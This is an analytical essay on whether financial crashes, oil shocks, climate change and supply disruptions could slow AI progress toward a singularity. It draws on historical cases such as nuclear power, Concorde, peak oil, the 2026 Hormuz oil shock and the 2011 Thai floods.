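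The crash that followed the collapse of internet shares in 2000 may be a better guide than the 2008 crisis to what a fall in AI shares would do. Anzoategui and colleagues found that American companies cut research spending more deeply, relative to the size of the economy, after that crash than after 2008. Of 29 sectors with large research budgets, 19 made cuts, and spending fell by about 20 per cent in both computers and software. Because new technologies take time to spread, any loss of productivity from those cuts would have appeared only after several years. A forecaster who checked in 2003 might therefore have concluded that the crash had done no harm.

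The deep recession of 1981 and 1982 did no lasting damage to productivity. The government and the central bank stimulated the economy aggressively, and output recovered quickly. After 2008, by contrast, interest rates were already close to zero and Congress resisted further spending. But Anzoategui and colleagues estimate that the stock of invented but unused technology was unusually large after the crisis, so some of the lost productivity could be recovered once businesses started investing again.

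Jurvetson's remark is closer to the truth about the price of computer chips than about how people use them. Chips kept getting cheaper after 2008, but many businesses put off the investments that would have let them use cheaper chips to change how they worked.

### Vaccines and car chips

The COVID-19 pandemic caused frustrating shortages, but it also led to a vaccine in record time. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine against it that December. The previous record was about four years, for the mumps vaccine in the 1960s.

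The scientists had already been working on messenger-RNA vaccines for decades. The changes in 2020 were mostly money and urgency. Governments ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so companies could build production lines while trials were still running. Regulators reviewed results as they came in. Because the coronavirus was spreading widely, the trials needed only months to collect enough infections to compare vaccinated with unvaccinated people. Few of these conditions apply to a drug for a slow disease such as Alzheimer's.

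Car manufacturers, by contrast, ran short of chips. When sales collapsed in the spring of 2020, they cancelled their orders, and chipmakers gave the capacity to makers of laptops and other electronics that people wanted at home. Car sales recovered within months, but by then the chip factories were full, and a new one takes several years to build. Throughout 2021, manufacturers left unfinished cars in car parks for lack of parts that often cost only a few dollars.

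A few months of lost demand led to about two years of disruption in the car industry. The five-month figure in the table assumes that growth resumes as soon as the shock ends, but recovery can take much longer if suppliers have closed plants or given their capacity to other customers.

### AI's dependence on rising investment

Few technologies have depended on investment as heavily as AI development does in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other capital equipment that year, up from about $410 billion in 2025. If their spending kept growing at that rate, it would reach about $7 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of current American GDP. Growth will probably slow before then, even without a crash.

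Progress would slow even if budgets only stopped growing. At the sixteen-month doubling time implied by Kurzweil's latest figures, the computing that a dollar buys grows by about 68 per cent a year. For the computing used in the largest training runs to grow fivefold a year, companies also have to triple their spending on those runs every year. If they held spending constant, a thousandfold gain in computing would take about 13 years instead of 4.3.

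*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in computing might affect AI's abilities. It uses a measure from the research organization METR called the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50 per cent success doubled about every seven months.

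Whitfill and colleagues model the horizon as depending on the computing used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers also need computing for the experiments that improve the algorithms, so a slowdown in computing slows the growth of both. Because the horizon and the supply of computing had each grown at a steady rate, they derive that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of computing halves that of the horizon.

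They then used OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030. Even without a recession, the company expects its spending to grow less steeply, which implies that its computing will grow more slowly from about 2028. On the old trend, AI systems would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2029, but with the slowdown they would do so in 2033. At an 80 per cent success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after growth has slowed.

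Whitfill and colleagues tested one prediction of the model on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share algorithms. Within each family, the horizon rose with computing roughly as predicted, although it flattened a little among the largest models. The team doesn't consider evidence from two families decisive. The model also assumes that computing, not the number of researchers, limits how fast algorithms improve. That assumption rules out Good's feedback loop running on software alone. If AI systems can find better algorithms without many more experiments, a fall in investment would cause less delay. Horizons have also grown faster recently than the seven-month doubling time suggests, so both sets of dates may be too late.

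A shortage of memory chips has shown that AI computing can't grow without limit, however much investors spend. The processors in AI data centres need stacks of very fast memory, and three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make nearly all of it. From late 2025, they moved production towards these stacks and other memory for data centres, so memory for phones and personal computers became scarce and prices rose steeply. Unlike the chip shortage of 2021, which began when buyers cancelled orders in a slump, this one came from a boom. An earlier slump in memory prices, in 2022 and 2023, made it worse. Manufacturers lost billions of dollars and cut investment, which left them with less capacity when AI demand took off. When memory prices rise, part of any increase in AI spending pays for the higher prices instead of more computing, so spending figures overstate how fast the supply of computing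 is growing.

If investors lost confidence in AI, the owners of data centres could keep running them or sell them cheaply to someone who would, as happened with the fibre-optic cable that telephone companies laid before the crash of 2000. A fall in share prices followed by a recovery within a year or two would probably delay AI development by about a year. For a lasting slowdown, most funders would have to decide at about the same time that the technology would not repay them, much as they did in 1973 and 1987. AI now has paying customers and the support of rival governments, which neither the academics in Lighthill's report nor the Mars planners had, so no single council or president could end it. But its present rate of growth also depends on investors putting in much more money each year than they did the year before.

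## What did oil shortages stop, and what did they leave alone?

In October 1973, Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped selling to the United States because it supported Israel in that month's war. By January the price of crude oil had roughly quadrupled, to nearly $12 a barrel. In the years that followed, nuclear power and supersonic airliners fell far short of 1960s forecasts that they would become common, but the oil shock explains only part of the shortfall.

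Forecasts about oil have also failed. In the 2000s, some people expected oil production to decline so soon that industrial society would break down long before any singularity.

### A thousand reactors by 2000

*Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, an official 1994 review by Gielecki and Hewlett, reports that in 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, expected the country to have between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. A large reactor of the time produced about one gigawatt, so the middle of that range was roughly a thousand reactors, and the common claim that American officials expected a thousand by 2000 is fair. In November 2003 the country had 104, according to Bodanski (2004), in *Nuclear Power Development*.

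The commission's earlier forecasts had been more cautious, and one of them was too low.

| Forecast made | For the year | Expected capacity (gigawatts) | Actual capacity (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 1980 | 40 | about 52 |
| 1967 | 1980 | 120–170 | about 52 |
| 1972 | 2000 | 825–1,500 | about 98 |

The second forecast, made five years closer to 1980, was much less accurate than the first. *Resources*, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, noted in its review of 1967 that the commission had consistently raised its projections. The commission was responding to a rush of orders that began in 1963, when General Electric agreed to build a plant at Oyster Creek in New Jersey for a fixed price. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) reports that utilities ordered 75 large plants within about four years. By 1967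 they were ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, when the largest plant in operation produced 255. Nobody had yet shown what such reactors would cost, and the manufacturers lost heavily on the early fixed-price contracts.

The nuclear industry was in trouble before the oil shock. Costs were rising by the end of the 1960s. In July 1971 a court ruled in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland that the Atomic Energy Commission had to consider all of a plant's environmental effects, not only radiation. The ruling helped create a large backlog of licence applications. That year, experiments also suggested that reactors' emergency cooling systems might not work as designed, and the hearings on new safety rules lasted eighteen months.

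The shock then had two opposite effects on nuclear power. It made reactors look cheap compared with oil-fired power stations, and in November 1974 a government plan called Project Independence projected that they would supply more than half of the country's electricity by the twenty-first century. But it also made electricity more expensive, so people used less of it. *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* (Davis, 2019) quotes an official report from late 1974, which found that utilities had postponed 70 reactors and cancelled nine by the end of that September, and which blamed an unexpected drop in demand and inflation that made it hard for utilities to raise money. Reactors suffered most because they cost more to build than other power stations and took about eight years. None of the reactors that American utilities ordered between 1974 and 1978 was ever finished.

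Utilities were already cancelling orders for nuclear plants before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, which many people blame for the cancellations. The Wilson Quarterly counted 40 cancelled orders in the four years before the accident and 61 in the years after it. The accident did turn public opinion against new plants.

A rough calculation suggests that weaker demand could explain only part of the shortfall. American electricity use had been growing by about 7 per cent a year. At that rate, use in 2000 would have been about six times its 1973 level, but it only doubled. The country therefore needed about a fifth of the new supply that the old trend implied. Dividing the 1972 forecast by five gives 165 to 300 gigawatts, which is still two to three times what existed in 2000. Construction costs, regulation and cheap coal have to account for the rest.

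France faced the same oil prices and built reactors faster. Its government launched a large programme in 1974, and by 2003 the country had 59 reactors and about three times as much nuclear capacity per person as the United States. France had little coal of its own, and its state-owned utility could borrow cheaply and build the same few designs repeatedly. An oil shock can therefore speed up nuclear construction or help end it, depending on who pays and what other fuels they have.

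### Airlines dropped Concorde before the shock

The oil shock explains even less about supersonic travel. In the 1960s the US aviation authority expected a market for about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. When the Anglo-French Concorde first flew in 1969, sixteen airlines held options on 74 aircraft, which reserved places in the production queue but could be given up. Pan Am and TWA gave up theirs on 31 January 1973, almost nine months before the embargo, and most of the others followed. Only British Airways and Air France, both state-owned, put Concorde into regular service, with seven aircraft each.

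Congress had already stopped funding Boeing's design for an American supersonic airliner in March 1971, after a campaign that stressed its cost, noise and possible damage to the atmosphere. In April 1973 the US government banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land, because sonic booms disturb people beneath the flight path. The ban limited supersonic airliners mainly to ocean routes, which made their market much smaller.

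Expensive fuel made a revival harder. Concorde burned about six barrels of fuel per passenger on an Atlantic crossing, roughly four times as much as a Boeing 747, so a rise of $9 a barrel added about $55 to the cost of carrying each passenger, compared with about $14 on a 747. That was a burden, but the fare was several hundred dollars and the passengers were rich. Even if oil had stayed at $3 a barrel, Concorde would still have had only about 100 seats and few places where it could fly at full speed.

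### Did predictions fail because they needed too much energy?

J. Storrs Hall, an engineer who writes about nanotechnology, gives a broader explanation in his book *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018). He rated how far the technologies predicted by mid-twentieth-century science-fiction writers and futurists had come true, then compared the ratings with the energy each technology would need. Those that needed little energy, such as pocket telephones, had mostly succeeded, while those that needed a great deal, such as flying cars and routine space travel, had mostly failed.

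Hall doesn't think the world ran short of energy. He points out that the energy people could use had grown by about 7 per cent a year for centuries, a trend he names after Henry Adams, the historian who derived a law of acceleration from coal. In the United States, energy use per person stopped growing in the 1970s. Hall believes nuclear power could have continued the trend, and he blames the halt on regulation, bureaucratic research funding and growing hostility to using energy at all.

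His pattern matches the scores that Albright's panel and the Army scientists gave to old forecasts, which were higher for information technology than for vehicles and other physical machines. The personal computer also appeared between the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, while reactor orders were collapsing.

It is harder to show that energy was the cause. Hall rated the predictions himself, and machines that use a lot of energy are usually also heavy, expensive and dangerous when they fail. A flying car with free fuel would still be noisy and would still need a skilled pilot or a very reliable computer. Computers had an advantage that had little to do with total energy supply, because smaller transistors were cheaper and faster and each used less power. Vehicles cannot shrink in the same way because they have to carry people.

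There are also exceptions in both directions. Air conditioning and mass air travel spread widely after 1973 even though they use enormous amounts of energy. Simon's 1965 forecast of machines that could do any human work failed for lack of ideas and computing power, even though electricity was cheap. The flat line for American energy use also partly reflects progress, because cars, refrigerators and lamps now do the same job with less energy.

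For decades AI needed little energy, but companies now plan data centres that draw a gigawatt or more, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. If Hall's rule is right, this makes forecasts of AI less likely to come true, because the predictions that failed most often on his list were those that needed a lot of energy.

### How Hubbert predicted the American peak

Peak oil is the point when oil production reaches its maximum and begins to decline. The idea became famous through M. King Hubbert, a Shell geologist who presented a forecast to an American oil-industry meeting in 1956.

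Hubbert's method assumed that an oil region's production starts at zero and must eventually return to zero. If production is plotted over time, the area under the curve is the total oil the region will ever produce. Hubbert estimated that total from geology and past discoveries. He already knew the curve up to 1956, so he sketched the rest to make the whole area match the total. For the United States, a total of 150 billion barrels put the peak at about 1965, and 200 billion put it at about 1970.

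Hubbert later described the curve with the same mathematics as Modis's S-curves. Let Q be the oil extracted so far, U the total that can ever be extracted, and k the initial growth rate. Production each year is then

k × Q × (1 − Q/U)

and it is highest when Q is half of U. The date of the peak is not very sensitive to the total. An extra third on the American estimate delayed the peak by only five years, because exponential growth uses up even a large addition quickly.

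American production peaked in 1970 and then declined for most of the next four decades, so the higher estimate gave almost exactly the right year. The peak also helped the 1973 embargo succeed. American producers could pump more during the Arab embargo of 1967, but by 1973 they had no spare capacity.

Hubbert's forecast for the whole world was much less accurate. He expected production to peak around 2000 at about 12.5 billion barrels a year, but actual production in 2000 was more than twice as high and still rising. He also assumed that a better source of energy would take over. *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, his paper, presented nuclear power as a supply that could last for thousands of years. Hubbert, the founder of the peak-oil movement, shared the optimism about reactors that proved wrong in the United States.

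### Shale oil

Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, two career oil-industry geologists, revived Hubbert's method in *The End of Cheap Oil*, an article in *Scientific American* in March 1998. They distrusted official reserve figures, partly because several OPEC countries had announced sudden large increases in the 1980s, when larger reserves entitled a member to a larger production quota. They estimated that the world had used about 800 billion barrels of conventional oil, the kind that flows readily from ordinary wells, and had about 1,000 billion left. The halfway point of 900 billion, where Hubbert's curve peaks, was only a few years away, so they expected production of conventional oil to begin declining before 2010.

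For a decade, events seemed to support them. Production of conventional crude stopped growing in about 2005, and the price rose from around $30 a barrel in 2003 to $147 in July 2008. But total oil production kept rising because companies learned to extract oil from shale, a rock so dense that oil hardly moves through it. They drill down to the layer and then sideways through it for a mile or more. Then they pump in water and sand under high pressure to crack the rock and hold the cracks open. Engineers had developed this combination of techniques for natural gas, and high oil prices made it worth trying for oil. American output, which had fallen to about 5 million barrels a day in 2008, passed its 1970 record in 2018 and exceeded 13 million by 2024.

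Campbell and Laherrère had written only about conventional oil, and they were nearly right about it. They knew that other kinds of oil existed but expected them to arrive too slowly to matter much. The method's underlying weakness is that it treats U as fixed. U is the amount of oil that people can extract at a price somebody will pay, so it can grow when a shortage raises the price. Hubbert's American curve described one technology, though for forty years it looked like a law of geology. Shale oil started a second curve, which is what Kurzweil says happens when a technology nears its limit.

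The supply of shale oil is limited. A typical well's output falls by more than half in the first year, so companies have to keep drilling just to maintain production, and American shale will peak too. But predicting that oil will eventually run short is very different from predicting a shortage before 2010.

### The peak-oil case against the singularity

The singularity and peak oil attracted some of the same readers in the 2000s, but people who accepted peak oil usually rejected the singularity. In *The singularity* (Resilience, 2008), the energy writer Kurt Cobb argues that believers in technological progress confuse technology with the cheap energy needed to run it. Without that energy, he argues, most people could not use the machines, and society could not have spared so many people to invent them. Fossil fuels then supplied 86 per cent of the world's energy, and companies were finding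 less and less new oil.

He also doubted that progress was speeding up. Cars still ran on the internal combustion engine after a hundred years, and fusion power was still decades away after fifty years of research. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, who argues that societies solve problems by becoming more complex and that each addition eventually brings less benefit than the one before. These points do not depend on oil, and they have held up better than the forecast of depletion. Bloom and colleagues' measurements of falling research productivity support a similar conclusion.

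Cobb wrote in December 2008, when a financial crisis had just followed a record oil price. To many readers, the crisis looked like the start of the predicted decline, but shale production was about to grow rapidly.

John Michael Greer, another peak-oil writer, expected a slow decline instead of a collapse. In *The Long View* (2019), he says he correctly predicted that the 2008 price spike would bring neither a technological rescue nor a catastrophe. He predicts centuries of what he calls the Long Descent, in which each price spike leads to panic and then to a dirtier and more expensive fuel, while living standards keep falling.

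Greer's version avoids the errors of people who expected a crash, but it is harder to test. Shale oil counts against a forecast of early shortage, but Greer can describe it as one of the "temporary gimmicks" he predicted. A decline that lasts for centuries could also include several decades of growth. He did make one prediction that can be checked, that energy prices would spike again and fuel would never again be as cheap as before the spike. If the 2026 rise in oil prices counts as that spike, a fall in crude oil to about $60 a barrel, roughly its price at the start of the year, would prove him wrong.

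The host of the C-Realm Podcast writes in *I've Started Saying "The Singularity" Without Irony* (2026) that peak oil persuaded him in 2007 to give up on the singularity. Kurzweil did not expect human-level AI until the late 2020s, and it seemed hopeless to expect research laboratories to keep running for another twenty years while fuel ran short. The 2008 crash seemed to confirm his view. He now thinks the peak oil movement was "substantially right about conventional oil and catastrophically wrong" about the consequences. Oil remained plentiful, and AI systems improved far more than he had thought possible.

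He supports this with a price comparison. Brent crude, the international benchmark, cost $91 when he wrote in 2026, during a blockade, and $75 in July 2006, or about $123 in 2026 money. The comparison depends on the year he chose, because the average price in 2003 was only about $50 in 2026 money.

He had argued that oil would run short and that the shortage would stop AI research. Oil did not run short between 2008 and 2025, so the second claim went untested in those years. The events of 2026 came closer to a test.

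### The oil shock of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf, almost stopped. About 20 million barrels of oil a day normally pass through it, a fifth of what the world uses, according to FXStreet's *Oil back to $100?*. Shipping companies stopped sending vessels and insurers withdrew cover or raised its price sharply, so no formal closure was needed.

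Crude exports from the Gulf fell from 18.8 million barrels a day in January to 3.4 million by June, according to Khaleej Times' *Oil markets brace for prolonged squeeze as Hormuz blockage deepens* (2026). The article also cites a JP Morgan estimate that world supply had fallen by 11.1 million barrels a day. That is about a tenth of the total, compared with roughly 7 per cent for the cuts of 1973. The World Bank's *Strait of Hormuz disruption sends oil prices surging* calls the disruption the largest oil shock in history.

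Prices rose much less than in 1973. Brent briefly passed $100 in July, and in August the United States warned that its naval blockade of Iran could continue indefinitely (Mishra, 2026, *Oil climbs amid US warning of prolonged Iranian naval blockade*). In October the price was just under $110, about 80 per cent higher than at the start of the year (The Straits Times, 2026, *Oil wavers near five-month high as Iran threats vie with flows*), whereas it had quadrupled in 1973 and 1974. One reason is that demand fell, by an estimated 5.1 million barrels a day according to JP Morgan, which closed almost half of the gap. Another is that the world economy now uses less than half as much oil per unit of output as it did in 1973.

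The worst forecast for the year has not come true. *Hormuz Closure Could Send Oil to $200 and Trigger Global Recession* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes three scenarios that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie set out in May. If the strait reopened by June, Brent would fall to about $80 by the end of the year. If it stayed largely closed until the end of December, Brent could approach $200 and the world economy would shrink. On 2 December the price was $96.30. *Oil Gains As Iran Sabre-Rattling Intensifies But Hormuz Flows Remain Intact* (Ship & Bunker, 2026) reports that five tankers had struck mines that week, but Gulf shipping had largely recovered and analysts at the bank ING expected an oil surplus in 2027. The $200 figure applied only if the closure lasted, and it did not, so it shouldn't count as a failed forecast, although people who remember only the headline may treat it as one.

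The shock had little visible effect on investment in AI. After their first-quarter results, about two months into the closure, the four largest spenders planned to invest far more in 2026 than in 2025. The main reason is probably that data centres run on electricity, and power stations now burn very little oil. In 1973, oil produced about a quarter of the world's electricity. It now produces less than 3 per cent, and less than 1 per cent in the United States, where many of the largest AI data centres are.

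AI was more exposed to a shortage of natural gas. The closure also cut off about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas, the form in which ships carry it. The United States produces more gas than it uses, but Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips for AI, imports nearly all of its gas and burns it for almost half of its electricity. A long interruption to Taiwan's gas imports could have reduced the supply of chips, however much American companies were willing to spend.

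AI development continued through the largest interruption of oil supplies on record, which many peak-oil writers would have thought impossible. But one year of evidence is not enough to tell how AI would fare in a permanent decline of the kind Cobb expected.

### Electricity for AI

Data centres, including those not used for AI, consumed about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. That is between 1.5 and 2 per cent of the world's total, or about what 55 large reactors would produce running constantly. At 15 per cent growth a year, roughly the recent rate, consumption would double in five years.

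Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate where such growth would have to end. If energy use grows at a constant rate r, it reaches any given limit after

ln(limit ÷ present use) ÷ r years.

One of their limits is waste heat. All the energy people use ends up as heat, and if they used about 22,000 times as much as today, the Earth's surface would have to reach the boiling point of water to radiate that heat into space. The natural logarithm of 22,000 is about 10, so energy use would reach this limit in 333 years at 3 per cent growth and in 67 years at 15 per cent. As with Hubbert's curve, the size of the limit has little effect on the date. Doubling it would add less than five years at the faster rate.

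The 67-year figure is too short even on these assumptions, because it applies the growth rate of data centres to all the energy people use, of which data centres account for only about 0.3 per cent. If data centres alone grew by 15 per cent a year, their energy use would reach the limit in about 106 years. The planet would become dangerously hot well before it boiled, but still decades after 2045. Nachtrieb and Smith show that exponential growth in energy use cannot continue for centuries on Earth, but the limits they describe would not prevent a singularity on Kurzweil's schedule.

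The more immediate limit is the time it takes to connect a data centre to the grid. Builders can finish a data centre in a year or two, but new transmission lines and power stations often take much longer. Manufacturers of gas turbines and large transformers also have long waiting lists. Companies worry more about the delay than about the price of electricity. Suppose a one-gigawatt data centre costs $40 billion, including $25 billion for chips that will be out of date in five years. At 7 cents a kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $600 million a year, so doubling the price would add $600 million a year. A year's wait for a connection would waste a fifth of the chips' useful life, worth about $5 billion.

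Some companies avoid the wait by building gas-fired generators beside their data centres. Others are paying to restart closed reactors. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island once its owner restarts it. The reactor had closed in 2019 because it could not compete with cheap gas.

By late 2025, companies had asked to connect more than 200 gigawatts of large new loads, mostly data centres, to the Texas grid, whose record demand is about 85 gigawatts. The state has since paused approvals. Many of the requests will not lead to a connection, because developers often apply in several places for a single project. Planners therefore face the same problem as the Atomic Energy Commission in 1967, when it treated a rush of orders as a forecast of demand. But even if only a fifth of the requested load is built, Texas will still need about 40 gigawatts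 more, nearly half its record demand.

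## Could climate change delay or pre-empt a singularity?

People kept burning the fossil fuels that peak-oil writers expected to run short, and have now warmed the Earth by about 1.4 °C since the second half of the nineteenth century. Some critics of the singularity argue that serious climate damage will come before superhuman machines can help. Climate change might also shrink the economy that pays for research, or flood the few factories that make an essential part.

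### A race against warming

In *No time for the singularity*, the science-fiction writer Karl Schroeder assumed for the sake of argument that computers would exceed human intelligence within about 25 years and quickly become godlike. He thought even godlike machines could not help unless people had solved the climate problem within a decade, using existing technologies such as wind power. The essay had appeared by June 2008, when Boing Boing's *Karl Schroeder* (2008) quoted it, so his climate deadline passed in 2018 and the 25 years end in about 2033.

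Nobody had solved the problem by 2018, and fossil fuel emissions reached a record in 2025. Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026) reports that researchers expect them to fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, partly because the Iran war made oil expensive. The researchers expect a rebound when the price comes down. According to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), current policies would lead to 2.8 °C of warming by 2100. Even in the UN report's most ambitious scenario, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8 °C around the middle of the century.

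*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, 2026) estimates that human-caused warming reached 1.37 °C in 2025 and is rising by 0.27 °C per decade. If that rate holds, warming will be about 1.5 °C in 2029, when Kurzweil expects human-level AI, and about 1.9 °C in 2045, when he expects the singularity. The rate could be from 0.2 to 0.4 °C per decade, which would put warming in 2045 at 1.8 to 2.2 °C.

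Schroeder wrote that "no amount of godlike thinking can reverse the irreversible". Extinction is irreversible, and sea-level rise is nearly so. Down To Earth's *Climate damage cost up to 4 times higher* reports that emissions up to 2050 under current policies could commit the world to another 30 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2300.

But machines can take carbon dioxide back out of the air. The thermodynamic minimum for separating a tonne of it is about 120 kilowatt-hours. The UN report's path back to 1.5 °C requires removing about 320 billion tonnes this century, which would take at least nearly 40,000 terawatt-hours, or about fifteen months of the world's present electricity output. Real machines need more than ten times as much. The job would be enormous but thermodynamically possible, and cheaper energy and better engineering would make it easier.

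Warming also has no single deadline after which help is useless. On current policies, about a third of the warming expected by 2100 would occur after 2045, the year Kurzweil forecasts for the singularity. A singularity then would come too late to prevent some of the damage, but it could still prevent a great deal. Even if Schroeder is right that the machines could not save us, his argument is not a reason to think they would arrive later.

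In *Get Real Ray*, Peter Russell argues that climate change, cyberattacks, debt, terrorism, nuclear war or epidemics could delay a singularity by breaking up the stable society that research needs. He writes that if ten such crises each have a 10 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 80 per cent. If the crises are independent, the correct figure is 65 per cent.

A larger problem is that a crisis can happen without stopping research. AI development continued through the global epidemic that began in 2020. If each of Russell's ten crises had a 10 per cent chance of happening and a one-in-five chance of derailing research when it did, the chance of at least one derailment would be about 18 per cent. He would object that major climate change is much more likely than 10 per cent, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is to stop laboratories from working.

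Some forecasts of collapse put it too late to pre-empt the singularity. Scientific American's *Apocalypse Soon* (2012) reports that Jorgen Randers, who worked on the computer model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, expected climate change to become devastating sometime after the middle of the century. That is later than Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity. Graham Turner, an Australian researcher, feared an earlier collapse caused by expensive oil. In the model run he thought the world was following, the economy falters from about 2015, but the world economy has grown in every year since then except 2020.

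In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) reached a conclusion close to Schroeder's, but his argument did not depend on a race. He thought people might have superintelligent AI and uploaded minds "a century hence", though he considered this less likely than enthusiasts supposed. The possibility did not, in his view, excuse anyone from dealing with war, poverty, disease or climate change. If forced to guess, he would have said that human-level AI would take many more centuries or millennia.

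Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking his ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. Yudkowsky's criticism has held up better than Aaronson's guess, but Aaronson's practical advice doesn't depend on that guess. Even if there is a 50% chance that machines will deal with warming from 2045, people will need the emission cuts they made earlier if the machines don't.

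### What warming might cost the economy

Estimates of the economic damage from climate change range from about 2 per cent of world output to more than 60 per cent. William Nordhaus built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, and its estimates are near the bottom of the range. Two statistical studies, by Matthew Kahn and colleagues in 2021 and by Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel in 2015, found larger losses. Common Dreams' *Scientists Warn 'Garbage' Models Underestimate Risk of Economic Collapse From Climate Crisis* (2026) cites higher figures from a British actuaries' institute and the Boston Consulting Group. The highest estimate comes from a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, which the journal has retracted.

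| Estimate | Conditions | Lost output |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's model, 2016 version | 3 °C | about 2% |
| Kahn and colleagues | High emissions, 2100 | about 7% |
| Burke, Hsiang and Miguel | High emissions, 2100 | about 23% |
| British actuaries | 2 °C by 2050 | 25% |
| Boston Consulting Group | 3 °C by 2100 | about a third |
| Kotz and colleagues (retracted) | High emissions, 2100 | 62% |

Retraction Watch (2025) reports that one group of critics found anomalies in the *Nature* paper's data for Uzbekistan. When they left that country out, the projected loss by 2100 was similar to that in earlier studies. Il Bo Live's *Il costo del cambiamento climatico resta alto* gives the corrected figure as 23 per cent. Another critic, Christof Schötz, argued that the paper understated its uncertainty so much that the results were not statistically significant.

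The authors agreed to the retraction on 3 December 2025. Their revised analysis lowers the income loss expected by mid-century from 19 to 17 per cent, with a wider margin of error, but Schötz says it doesn't resolve his objection. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), a statement from the authors' institute, said they would submit a new version for peer review. A year later, no reviewed version seems to have appeared. Until one does, neither the original nor the revised figures should carry much weight, but the retraction is not evidence that the damage will be small.

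The other estimates disagree partly because economists don't know whether a hotter climate lowers output once or slows its growth year after year. Cutting annual growth by even 0.3 percentage points would leave output about 20 per cent lower after 75 years. Economists try to settle this by comparing hot and cool years in many countries, but the records are short, and a hot year may affect a farming country differently from an oil exporter.

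In *Cargo Cult Climate Economics*, the political scientist Roger Pielke (2026) describes a preprint by Finbar Curtin and Matt Burgess, who retested three influential studies, including those of Burke and Kahn. By Pielke's account, a few unusual observations drive the results. Pielke has long criticized this research, and his own reanalysis of another estimate, *A $28 Trillion Mistake*, has not been peer reviewed, but it includes a check that anyone with the data and code can repeat. He reports that the estimated loss was $28 trillion with temperatures in Celsius, $43 trillion in Fahrenheit and $359 trillion in Kelvin. If he is right, the calculation is faulty, because the damage cannot depend on the unit used to measure temperature.

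Many climate scientists think the models err in the other direction. Researchers at the University of Exeter consulted 68 of them and concluded in a report that economic models systematically underestimate the damage, because they leave out abrupt changes such as the collapse of an ice sheet and the way one disaster can set off another. There are no past data on events that have not happened yet, so we should treat the low estimates as incomplete and the high ones as partly guesswork.

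Nearly all these figures compare the future economy with the larger one that might have existed without warming. Tempi's *La catastrofica ritrattazione dello studio ultra catastrofista di "Nature" sul clima* (2025) illustrates this with growth of 1.5 per cent a year, which would triple world output in 75 years. After a 20 per cent loss, output would still be about two and a half times today's, and even after the 62 per cent loss in the retracted estimate, it would be slightly larger than today's.

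A smaller economy could therefore still pay for AI research. The $725 billion that the four largest technology companies planned to invest in 2026 is less than 1 per cent of world output. If computing for AI kept growing fivefold a year, a one-time cut of a fifth in that computing would delay developers by about seven weeks. A long delay would require climate damage to stop investment from growing, perhaps through war or a financial crisis, and the estimates in the table provide little information about that possibility.

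### The 2011 floods in Thailand

A flood can also interrupt the production of a technology without doing much harm to the world economy. In 2011 Thailand made about 40 per cent of the world's hard-disk drives. That October, after months of heavy monsoon rain, water broke through the defences of seven industrial estates north of Bangkok and reached about 800 factories. The floods killed more than 800 people, and the World Bank estimated the damage and losses at about $46 billion.

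Western Digital, which made about 60 per cent of its hard drives in Thailand, lost the use of both its factories there. Its shipments fell from 58 million drives in the third quarter of 2011 to about 29 million in the fourth. Its rival Seagate's factories stayed dry, but Seagate ran short of components because the floodwater had also reached suppliers of parts such as motors. Worldwide drive shipments fell by about 30 per cent in one quarter.

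Manufacturers' average price for a hard drive rose from about $51 to $66. Some shop prices doubled or tripled within weeks as buyers rushed to stock up. Western Digital restarted production at one site within about seven weeks, and the industry's shipments had largely recovered by the middle of 2012. But a gigabyte of disk storage cost more than it had before the flood until about 2013.

The long-run trend changed at around the same time. Before the flood, the price of a gigabyte had been falling by about 40 per cent a year, but since then it has fallen by roughly 10 to 15 per cent a year. The flood explains the price spike and about two lost years, but the later slowdown probably had other causes. Engineers were already finding it harder to pack more data onto each disk, and the industry was shrinking to three manufacturers through mergers announced in the spring of 2011, months before the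 flood.

AI research did not noticeably suffer. The neural network that started the modern boom won an image-recognition contest in autumn 2012, while hard drives were still expensive.

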